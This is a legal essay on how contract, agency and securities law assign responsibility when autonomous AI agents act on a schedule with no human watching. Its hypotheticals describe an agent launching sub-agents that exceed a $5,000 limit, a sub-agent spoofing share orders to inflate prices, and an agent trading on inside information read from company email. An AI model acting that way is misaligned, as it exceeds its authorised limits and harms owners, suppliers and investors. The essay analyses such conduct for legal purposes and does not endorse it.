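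In the stock example, a payment service that kept one running total for the whole task would have accepted the first $5,000 order and refused the rest. Blocking those orders is better than having a right to sue somebody for $15,000. But this works only if the service checks every order against that total, and the outside company's sub-agent may have ordered through its own account. Explaining the plan in advance would have helped only if someone was awake at 02:00 to read it, or if the agent had to wait for approval. When such controls fail, someone still has to decide who pays. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose software quoted the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software, but other owners may be less willing to absorb the cost.

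### When the program does something nobody wanted

Ball proposes a version of the tool view with an exception. Users would be responsible for what their AI models do, including crimes committed on the users' behalf, unless a model "wildly violates the scope" of its employment. The developer's user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's prompts would define that scope. Ball contrasts an AI agent that books a flight through an airline's website with one that gets the ticket by kidnapping the son of the airline's chief executive. In the second case, the user might not be liable, and the developer might be. Ball would leave the cases in between to the courts or a specialised tribunal, which would adapt agency law as disputes arose.

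This brings back something like the frolic defence that DeMott rejects, but it would probably not help the shop much. A sub-agent that orders too much stock is still doing its assigned job, though badly. The same goes for one that accidentally damages a wholesaler's records while placing an order. The shop would have a better argument if the sub-agent had broken into the wholesaler's system to get a lower price.

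Cheong and colleagues doubt that scope of employment can work as a test for AI agents. Courts often ask whether an employee was serving a personal purpose, and an AI agent has no personal purposes. Ball's version partly avoids this problem, because a court could compare what the agent did with its written instructions without considering its motives. But the user may never have seen the developer's instructions, and Ball accepts that this could matter.

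Deciding case by case also leaves people uncertain about their legal position until enough cases have gone to court. Ball, who describes the proposal as speculative, replies that nobody could foresee enough of the complications to write a complete code, whereas common-law courts have dealt with disobedient and careless agents for centuries. This argument is fair for ordinary mistakes such as excess stock, but weaker for the fourth sub-agent, because courts would first have to decide whose tool it was.

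Mukherjee and Chang agree that an AI agent is not a person, but they worry that its independence hides the human choices behind it. The blame may then fall on the nearest human. After a fatal collision involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. In the stock example, that person is Dana, whose name is on the schedule.

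Their remedy is a "permeable legal fiction". For the purposes of evidence, a court would examine the AI system somewhat as it would examine a person, then attribute what it finds to the people and companies responsible for the system. The goal the developer built into the system would be evidence of intent. The system's predictions and warnings would be evidence of what its developer or user could have foreseen, and its safeguards, or lack of them, would be evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care.

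The court then draws a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, with arrows for who influenced whom, and decides how much weight to give each arrow. In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches "ScraperBots" that copy protected material. If the developer put speed ahead of legal compliance and ignored the system's warnings about copyright, the court gives heavy weight to the developer's influence and little to the innocent user's. If the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's influence also gets heavy weight. Launching the ScraperBots does not break the chain of responsibility, because the developer created the risk that this would happen.

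The third part of the test draws on a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a shared spending cap for sub-agents would cost the orchestrator's developer $1 per customer each year, and that without it one customer in 1,000 would overspend by $15,000 in a year. The expected loss is $15 per customer, so the developer should have included the cap. If only one customer in 100,000 overspent by that much, the expected loss would be 15 cents, and leaving out the cap would not be careless by this measure.

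Applying the method to the corrupted records would mean examining the outside company's testing and any earlier warnings in its logs. Dana's arrow would probably have a low weight, since Dana set a limit and had no reason to expect a second company's involvement. But most of the evidence is in the companies' own files, and a small wholesaler may not be able to afford the litigation needed to obtain it. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the weights are also a matter of judgement, but answer that courts already make such judgements about negligence and need a more orderly way to make them. The method also measures fault, so it doesn't establish whether the shop owes the suppliers $20,000.

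### *Moffatt* and *Mobley*

Few tribunals have considered these questions. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger. Riedl and Desai describe the chatbot as having authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

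That result fits the tool view, but the tribunal based liability on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, not on a general rule that companies must answer for everything their software does. The case also involved a single company's chatbot on its own website, so the tribunal did not have to decide who the user was.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, comes closer to the position of the orchestrator's developer. Workday sells recruitment software with AI features that employers use to assess job applicants. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley alleges that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that it disadvantaged some groups, whether or not anyone intended this. He argues that Workday is liable as an "agent", not as his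 prospective employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed.

The alleged agent in this case is Workday, the company, not its software. The theory is therefore consistent with § 1.04(5), and a victory for Mobley would not make any program a legal agent. It would show that a company can be liable for the work its software does for customers, even though the customers use it. But the claims rest on discrimination statutes, so a court might not extend the reasoning to corrupted records or excess stock.

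In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Lin thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave its recommendations.

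The claims have since widened. In an amended complaint, the plaintiffs stressed that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters (HR Dive, 2026). In June 2026, Judge Lin let nationwide claims under California's discrimination law proceed because she found the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday participated in the misconduct from California (Miller, 2026). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the federal age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

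More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up and to refuse to certify the proposed classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that no evidence shows the software scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

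Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated. If the job-by-job argument succeeds, the responsibility of a developer like the orchestrator's might also depend on how each shop had set up the product. Proving that responsibility would then be expensive for any one shop or wholesaler.

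## Who has acted when a schedule or an event starts the task?

The shop's AI agent places its orders at 02:00, when nobody there is awake. Contract statutes have covered orders like these since the 1990s, when companies were already letting their computers order goods from each other. The statutes generally treat them as the act of whoever was using the computer. Other rules depend on what the user knew or intended, which is harder to establish when the user was asleep.

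### Contracts that no person reviews

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that most US states have enacted. Section 2(6), which DeMott quotes, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without an individual's review. This covers a program that sends the first order as well as one that answers somebody else's. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* requires only that one side's acts normally go unreviewed for a transaction to be automated, so an order can still qualify if a person at the supplier reads it.

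Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". The official comment explains that a person's acts include those of their human agents and their electronic agents. In one of its examples, which is close to Dana's schedule, someone's computer is programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information, and it issues a purchase order in that person's name. The order is that person's act, just as it would be if an authorised employee had typed it.

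Under section 14 of the Maine Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transaction Act* (UETA), the two sides' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The shop therefore cannot avoid the first $5,000 order because everyone was asleep. It could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which UETA does not change.

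Section 14 also helps when a person's action starts the program. A person who deals with an electronic agent can form a contract by doing something they were free not to do, if they know or have reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the transaction. A shopper who clicks "buy" on a website meets this test. If a shopper takes the last jar of coffee off the shelf and the lower stock count makes the shop's AI agent order more, the shopper has not met the test, and the order is the shop's.

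The federal E-SIGN Act covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce and took effect in October 2000, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not identify that person, so a court must look to other law, such as UETA or agency law. New York has its own electronic signature statute instead of UETA. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* quotes a state appellate court that applied E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts even to transactions within the state.

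### The person who uses the system

A United Nations commission drafted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce for countries to enact. Under article 13, a message counts as the originator's if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". Dana set up the AI agent on behalf of the shop, so the shop is the originator.

The 1996 wording assumes that each business programs or operates its own system, or has someone do so on its behalf. The commission, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. In its guide to that law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that businesses now also use systems that other companies design and run, and that the businesses using them have little control over them. Article 7 of the 2024 law lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they have not agreed, it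 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

According to the guide, an action is attributed to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the type of contract, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The person need not know about the individual steps. The law also covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

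The guide distinguishes the user of a system from a company that operates it as a service, which partly answers who was using the fourth sub-agent. The outside company operated the sub-agent, but the shop was using it to buy stock, so the fourth order probably belongs to the shop, though the outside company's control over the settings leaves some doubt. Even if the order is the shop's, article 7 does not prevent the shop from bringing a claim against the outside company. Nor does it decide who pays for the wholesaler's corrupted records, because it applies only to forming and performing contracts.

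Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The shop might meet the first condition for the three extra orders, but it would probably fail the second because each of the four suppliers saw only one order of an ordinary size. The shop would have a better chance if one supplier had received all four orders for the same goods within a minute.

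A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the UN Information Service (2024) reports that over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce. Businesses can also settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

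### Whose knowledge counts, and when?

In many legal systems, a buyer who knows that a seller quoted a price by mistake cannot hold the seller to it. This rule is hard to apply when two programs make the contract and no person knows about it until later. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main market-maker on it, constantly offering to buy and sell. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer obtain prices from other exchanges, and the number of orders on Quoine's exchange gradually fell. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether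 on their behalf at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

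Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed. In their view, the customers had not been mistaken about the terms of the trades and had, at most, wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the majority looked at the state of mind of the person who wrote it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contract, because otherwise someone could learn of a mistake after finishing a program and leave it running to profit.

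The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely, but did not think it could happen only by mistake. There was no evidence that he learned of Quoine's problems before the trades, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He considered the answer obvious, because at 6:15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 had not suffered by relying on them and no third party had acquired the bitcoin.

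The majority found it artificial to imagine a person examining trades that the parties had agreed to leave to programs. Mance thought it just as artificial to judge a trade by what Boonen could foresee long before it happened. The majority's approach makes automated trades more certain, which is valuable on an exchange where a program may resell what it buys within seconds. But it lets a business keep a windfall that any human trader would have recognised as an error.

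Neither approach would help the shop cancel its extra orders, because a single $5,000 order would not have looked wrong to a supplier. It is also unclear how far the majority's test applies to AI agents, since the majority tied it to deterministic programs and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

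It can also be hard to identify the programmer. Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed almost all of its software. In the stock example, Dana wrote the instruction, but the orchestrator's developer wrote the software that could split one order into four. The developer may have known this could happen, but it would be odd to attribute everything the developer knew to the shop. It is more natural to ask what Dana knew, even though Dana programmed almost nothing.

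### Trades arranged in advance

US securities law has a more detailed rule about decisions that take effect later. Insider trading includes buying or selling a company's securities on the basis of important non-public information, in breach of a duty. Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appears in a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations as eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. Under this rule, a person trades on the basis of such information if they are aware of it when they trade. Executives often have inside information, so the rule gives them a defence for trades they arranged before they learned it. The main conditions are:

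- Before learning the information, the person made a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan.
- The arrangement specified the amount, price and date, or included a "written formula or algorithm, or computer program" for determining them. Alternatively, it gave the person no further influence over the trades, and anyone who did have influence was unaware of the information.
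- The trade followed the arrangement, and the person did not alter it or make an offsetting trade.
- The person entered into the arrangement in good faith and continued to act in good faith.
- Enough time passed before the first trade. Directors and officers must wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company publishes its results for the quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Most other people must wait 30 days, though the company itself has no waiting period.

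The SEC introduced the waiting periods in amendments published in the Federal Register (2022). Directors and officers who adopt a written plan must also certify that they have no inside information at the time. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades ends the plan and creates a new one, so the person must meet the conditions again, including the waiting period.

Like the majority in the Singapore case, the SEC considers a person's earlier state of mind, but only if the earlier decision left that person little to decide afterwards. Dana's instruction would not meet that standard because it set a $5,000 limit but left the AI agent to choose the goods, quantities, suppliers and prices.

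The text of the rule also does not clearly settle what happens when an AI agent with access to inside information decides the trades. Suppose an executive with no inside information adopts a plan that lets an agent decide when to sell shares, and the agent can read the company's email. It finds a message about an unannounced loss and sells. The executive could argue that the agent is a computer program that determines the trades, and that no other person with inside information influenced them. The SEC could reply that a program that can decide on what basis to sell is not like a formula, or that the executive did not act in good faith by giving it access to the email.

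### Whose name is on the schedule?

Scheduling software usually runs a task under an account, even when the account's owner is absent. GitHub calls this account the "actor". The actor can change without anyone deliberately taking over the schedule. For example, a user who changes which version of the code is the default can become the actor for its scheduled workflows. Someone who edits the timing of an inactive schedule reactivates it and becomes the actor. GitHub notifies the person who last edited the timing about later runs. The author of a task, the person whose name it runs under and the person who receives its notifications can therefore be three different people.

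A company that manages its employees' GitHub accounts can stop a departing employee's schedules by closing the account through its identity system. If it only removes the person from one GitHub organisation, the schedules keep running. GitHub disables schedules in public repositories after 60 days without activity. Its documentation gives no such limit for private repositories, where a business would normally keep its internal code.

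The name can be even less informative when an event starts the run. When someone uploads a change to the code, GitHub displays the account that uploaded it, which may not belong to the person who wrote the change. If the upload used a deploy key, which is a credential for a repository rather than a person, GitHub displays the administrator who verified the key when it was added, even if that administrator knows nothing about the upload.

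Unix computers have long used a scheduler called cron, which keeps a list of timed commands for each user and runs them under that user's account. Linux, a Unix-like system, also has an audit system that assigns a login identifier when a user logs in, and every program the user starts inherits it. The identifier stays the same if the user switches to an administrator's account, so the log still shows who logged in. When cron starts a job, the job usually gets the identifier of the schedule's owner, even though the owner has not logged in. A background service that starts with the computer normally has no login identifier, so if the service runs an AI agent in response to an event, the audit log may not name any user as having started it.

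### Before and after Dana leaves

While Dana works at the shop, these rules mostly give the same result. An order within the limit is the shop's act, because Dana set up the AI agent as part of the job. If a court needs to know what the shop knew, it can start with Dana, who wrote the instruction and can still see the results. The schedule also runs under Dana's name.

A month after Dana leaves, the order is still the shop's act. UETA does not require the person who set up an electronic agent to remain employed, and most of the factors in the UNCITRAL guide still point to the shop, which keeps the system running and receives the goods. But a system like GitHub's could still run the schedule under Dana's name and send the notifications to Dana's inbox. If a successor later changed a disabled schedule from 02:00 to 03:00, the schedule could start running again under the successor's name, even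 if the successor had never read the instruction.

Dana's departure matters more when the outcome depends on what someone knew. Suppose a wholesaler lists a $400 case of olive oil at $4 by mistake, and the AI agent orders 50 cases. If a court extended the Singapore majority's test to this agent, it would ask whether Dana wrote the instruction to exploit such errors, and whether anyone running the agent learned of the wrong price before the order and let it go ahead. Dana only wanted full shelves, so if nobody has watched the agent since Dana left, the shop would keep the oil for $200. It might have lost the bargain if a successor had noticed the price before the order.

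That would give businesses a reason to leave their agents unattended. Mance's test avoids this problem because any reasonable buyer would recognise a 99% discount on olive oil as a probable error. His test also seems better suited to AI agents, which can sometimes recognise an error. If the agent had logged the price as an obvious mistake, it would be strange for a court to uphold the sale because no human had read the log.

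### Does the agent make a new decision each night?

B2C2's program applied fixed rules, but Dana's AI agent has to work out each night what "running low" means and how to restock. It might place one order on Monday and launch four sub-agents on Tuesday, with the same stock on the shelves. One could object that the agent is making a new decision that no person has made, rather than carrying out one that Dana already made.

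The sources give this objection some support. The Singapore majority could infer Boonen's intentions because his program would do only what he had programmed it to do. Under Rule 10b5-1, changing the amount, price or timing of the trades creates a new plan. UETA's drafters also assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its preset programming. They foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

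But a person can leave later choices to someone or something else. A shop that tells a human buyer to use their judgement has not chosen the coffee, yet it has to pay for any coffee the buyer orders within their authority. The 2024 model law likewise attributes an action to the person who uses the system, and explicitly includes systems whose responses vary. The shop decided, through Dana, to let an AI agent do its ordering, so Tuesday's orders can be the shop's acts even if it did not decide on them.

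The objection is stronger where a rule depends on knowledge or intention. Dana's instruction shows that Dana wanted to restock the shop and spend no more than $5,000. It shows almost nothing about whether Dana expected four sub-agents, because the same words could lead to one order or four. A claimant who must prove that someone intended or knew about the extra orders will need other evidence, such as earlier logs that a manager read.

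The agent can also change while the instruction stays the same. Suppose the orchestrator's developer installs a new AI model after Dana leaves, and the new model is the first to split orders among sub-agents. Under Rule 10b5-1, an executive who made a similar change to the amount in a trading plan would have had to adopt a new plan. But nobody at the shop made or approved this change. That supports a claim by the shop against the developer, though the suppliers can still reply that the shop was using the agent to buy their goods.

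Regular renewal would make it easier to establish what the shop knew. If the schedule expired every 60 days unless an employee reviewed recent orders and approved it again, a court could ask what that employee had seen. Without such a rule, Dana may still be the last person to have made a decision about the schedule, even years after leaving the shop.

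## When does power over an actor create liability in securities law?

Under US securities law, a control person can be liable for violations by someone under their power. Congress adopted the rule in the 1930s, partly to stop people evading the law "by organizing dummies who will undertake the actual things forbidden" (quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Hollinger v. Titan Capital Corp*, 1990). The rule might seem to suit AI agents, since somebody can usually stop an agent even when nobody started its latest task.

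Suppose Dana's schedule invests the shop's spare cash instead of restocking its shelves. Each night at 02:00, the AI agent prepares share orders for the next day, with the same $5,000 limit. After Dana leaves, it launches four sub-agents, and each buys $5,000 of shares in the same small company. The outside company's sub-agent then enters large buy orders and cancels them before anyone can fill them, a practice called spoofing. The cancelled orders cost nothing, so they don't count toward the limit, but they make demand for the shares look higher than it is. The sub-agent sells its shares at the resulting higher price to an investor, who later wants the money back.

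### What the statutes require

Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to anyone who "directly or indirectly, controls any person liable" under the Act or its rules. The control person is jointly and severally liable with the violator, so a claimant can collect the full amount from either. A 2010 amendment clarified that the SEC can also use the provision. The control person escapes liability if it acted in good faith and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation.

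Section 15 of the Securities Act of 1933, in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*, is narrower than § 20(a). It covers control over people who are liable for false registration statements or for certain unlawful or misleading sales of securities. Control persons have a defence if they did not know the facts behind the violation and had no reasonable ground to believe in them. On the wording alone, a manager who honestly missed obvious signs of fraud might have a defence under § 20(a) but not under § 15. In practice, courts generally interpret the two sections in the same way, as Drylewski notes in *Control Person Liability*. The investor's complaint about spoofing would fall under § 20(a).

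A control claim requires a primary violation, so the claimant must first prove that someone else broke securities law. Most fraud claims rest on § 10(b) of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which require scienter, a state of mind that includes intent to deceive. Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which the Ninth Circuit defines as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or could not have missed.

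The claimant must then show control, which neither statute defines. The SEC's *Definitions* (2024) define it as the power to direct "the management and policies of a person" through voting shares, a contract or other means. The SEC wrote this definition for company filings, but some courts use the same wording to decide liability.

Courts disagree about whether a defendant must have used their power over the violator to be liable. Under the SEC's wording, having the power is enough. Drylewski describes an Arizona case in which the court refused to rule for a company chairman before trial because his position obliged him to supervise the company, even though he had not taken part in the alleged misstatements or had not known of them. The Eleventh Circuit requires the defendant to have actually used power over the violator. The Eighth Circuit requires the defendant to have controlled the violator's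 general operations and to have had power over the specific acts, whether or not the defendant used that power. A minority shareholding or a few board seats will not usually be enough under any of these tests.

### Must the control person have done something wrong?

In *Hollinger*, Emil Wilkowski sold securities for a brokerage firm, Titan Capital, from the office of a financial counselling firm called Painter. He got clients to write cheques to him personally, kept the money, and sent them fake receipts on Titan's stationery. Titan had learned of his old forgery conviction and kept him on. The court thought a jury might find Titan negligent for not telling clients about the conviction, but could not find it reckless, so Titan had not committed fraud itself.

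Titan was nevertheless Wilkowski's control person. A salesperson needs a registered broker to trade legally, so Titan could have cut off his access to the market, and the law required Titan to supervise him. Calling him an independent contractor in their contract did not change this. Painter was not a control person, because it was not a broker and the clients had no evidence that it had power over what Wilkowski did with their money.

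The Ninth Circuit rejected Titan's argument that it could be liable only if it was a "culpable participant" in the fraud. The clients had to prove the violation and Titan's control, and Titan then had to prove its good faith. Written procedures alone were not enough. Titan had to show that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. The Tenth Circuit (1998) also places the burden of proving good faith on the defendant.

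The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, requires more of the claimant. Its leading statement is in *ATSI Commns v. Shaar Fund; ATSI Commns v. Wolfson* (2007), in which a company accused several investors of manipulating its share price downwards. The claimant must show not only a violation and control but also that the defendant was "in some meaningful sense, a culpable participant" in the fraud. ATSI had not adequately alleged a violation, so its claim failed before the court had to apply the culpability test. The court took that test from its earlier decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. First Jersey Securities, Inc* (1996), an SEC case against a brokerage firm and the man who ran it, Robert Brennan.

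Even courts that require culpable participation disagree on what it means. According to Drylewski, some trial courts accept something close to recklessness, while the Third Circuit has required that the defendant knew of the violation and consciously intended to help. In an earlier case, *SEC v. J.W. Barclay*, the Third Circuit held that a brokerage's former president could be liable for a penalty the firm owed the SEC if he had induced the firm not to pay and had culpably participated in the nonpayment.

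The disagreement matters most at the start of a lawsuit. A 1995 statute requires people suing for securities fraud to set out specific facts that support a strong inference about the defendant's state of mind, usually before they can obtain the defendant's documents. Control involves no state of mind, so a short, plain allegation of it is often enough. But a claimant who must also allege culpable participation needs facts about what the control person knew. A&O Shearman's *SDNY Allows Control Person Claims to Proceed Against Food Bev Executive* describes a New York case in which the judge rejected an executive's arguments that the complaint failed to show control or culpable participation. Culpable participation would be harder to allege if the control person had never looked at what an AI agent was doing.

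Graves (2025), in *Controlling the Controllers*, prefers the Ninth Circuit's rule because broader liability would encourage officers and directors to monitor the people they control. The wording of § 20(a) also supports that rule, since it presents good faith as an exception to liability. A defendant who supervised properly may still have to prove it in an expensive lawsuit, but is more likely than the claimant to have the evidence.

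*Hollinger* also held that § 20(a) adds to an employer's ordinary vicarious liability and does not replace it. An employer whose salesperson commits fraud on the job can therefore be liable even if it supervised the salesperson well. Two judges dissented on this point because they thought it illogical for Congress to give a good-faith defence to someone who sets up a dummy company and deny it to a lawful employer. The majority answered that Congress had extended liability to people who would not otherwise have been liable, such as controlling shareholders, and had given them a defence in return.

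### Acting through another person

Section 20(b) makes it unlawful to do "through or by means of any other person" anything that the Exchange Act would forbid the defendant to do directly. If the shop's owner had told Dana to spoof, the owner would have broken the law through Dana. The owner would be a violator, not a control person, so § 20(a)'s defence would not apply. But the Sixth Circuit held in *SEC v. Coffey* (1974) that the defendant must have knowingly used the other person to commit the illegal act. In the example, nobody at the shop knew about the cancelled orders, so the investor could not rely on § 20(b).

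The section also does little to make people liable for what software does, because it too requires an "other person". This usually does not matter. Someone who emails false news to investors has deceived them directly, so no court would ask whether the email program was an "other person".

Section 20(e) covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a violator, which might include a software developer who ignored repeated reports of spoofing. But only the SEC can enforce it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private claimants cannot sue for aiding and abetting under § 10(b).

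### The vanishing defendant

The Exchange Act defines a "person" as a natural person, a company or a government body. An AI agent is none of these, so it cannot commit the violation that a control claim requires. Even complete power over the agent does not make anyone a control person if no person has broken the law.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, says that liability depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", which is difficult when no human directs each step (the firm's summary of his article, *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). He calls this problem "the vanishing defendant". The article itself, *Agentic AI And Securities Law* (Hall, 2026), treats it as the most fundamental difficulty that AI agents create for securities law. Davis Polk reports that Hall argues in another article in the series that the law on market manipulation assumes an actor who intends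 to mislead the market.

Spoofing, for example, is placing an order while intending to cancel it. That intent distinguishes a spoof from other cancelled orders, since traders often cancel for innocent reasons, such as a change in the price. An AI agent might discover that entering and cancelling orders raises the price, and keep doing so, without anyone having wanted it to.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, find the same problem in the law on futures and other commodity markets, which defines spoofing by intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces that law, has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms. In December 2024 its staff reminded firms that existing rules apply when they use AI, but did not explain how to establish intent when an AI agent chose the orders. Intent may be even harder to establish in criminal cases, and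 Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

The tool view of AI agents suggests that whoever used the software is the primary violator. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at the person or company that deployed the AI system, as it writes in *Agentic AI Part II*. In a paper that Jones Walker summarises, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without treating the system as a person.

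Brokers have begun to write this answer into their terms. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect another company's AI agent to a separate trading account and allow the agent to trade without asking for approval. According to LexBlog, Robinhood treats the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own. The terms settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears the losses, but not whether a regulator would treat Robinhood or the agent's developer as an investment adviser. They also do not bind an investor on the other side of the trade.

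Treating the user as the violator fully solves the problem when a rule does not require intent. A company that sells unregistered securities through an AI agent breaks the registration rules even if nobody noticed the sale. For fraud, the claimant must still show that some person had the necessary state of mind, and recklessness is probably the best argument. If a manager at the shop had read last week's log, seen hundreds of cancelled orders and left the agent running, a court might find the danger too obvious to miss. Recklessness would be harder to show if nobody had read the log, because *Hollinger* held that even inexcusable negligence is not enough. The shop could therefore be better off for having ignored its agent, as in the example of the mispriced olive oil.

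A court could not easily apply Section 20(a) by treating the AI agent as the controlled "person". The section makes the control person liable "to the same extent as such controlled person", and software does not owe anyone damages, so the control person would have no liability to share.

Congress could instead write a new rule, and Hall argues it should do so promptly. Davis Polk quotes him, in the last article of his series, contrasting this with US regulators' trial-and-error enforcement on cryptocurrency. One existing proposal, the FAIRR bill of 2023, would make anyone who deploys AI strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable preventive steps, according to Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*. That is close to the Ninth Circuit's reading of § 20(a), but with software in place of the controlled person.

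Choudhuri thinks blanket liability would discourage useful products, because people would have to pay for behaviour they could not have foreseen. She would vary the standard with the AI system's purpose and autonomy, how closely people supervised it, and how predictable the harm was. A company that used an autonomous system to write the documents for its initial public offering, without meaningful safeguards, would be strictly liable. If AI only helped draft a routine report under close human supervision, a claimant would have to prove scienter. Her proposal would probably expose the shop to more liability than it faces now, because nobody was supervising the agent. But it barely covers tasks shared by several companies, and the shop and the outside company could each argue that the other should have been supervising the fourth sub-agent.

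### Two cases about code that runs itself

Courts have not yet applied these rules to an AI agent that trades shares by itself. The nearest cases concern smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Smart contracts follow fixed rules, unlike AI agents, but both raise the question of who is responsible when a program runs without an operator.

The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO began with bZeroX, a company that ran software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run the software. The founders told members that the change would protect the business from regulators. In September 2022 the CFTC fined the company and its founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO for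 offering illegal trades, acting as an unregistered broker and not checking customers' identities.

The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups argued that the DAO was only a technology and that the CFTC should have identified and served individual members. Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no formal company. The lawsuit was against the people who governed the software by voting, not the software itself. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute, fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut its website.

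The case shows that people cannot avoid responsibility merely by handing a program to a loosely organised group. But it was an easier case than the shop's because the members could vote to change the software and the violations did not depend on anyone's intent. The judgment also carries less weight than a contested one because it was entered by default, and the judge heard no defence from the DAO itself.

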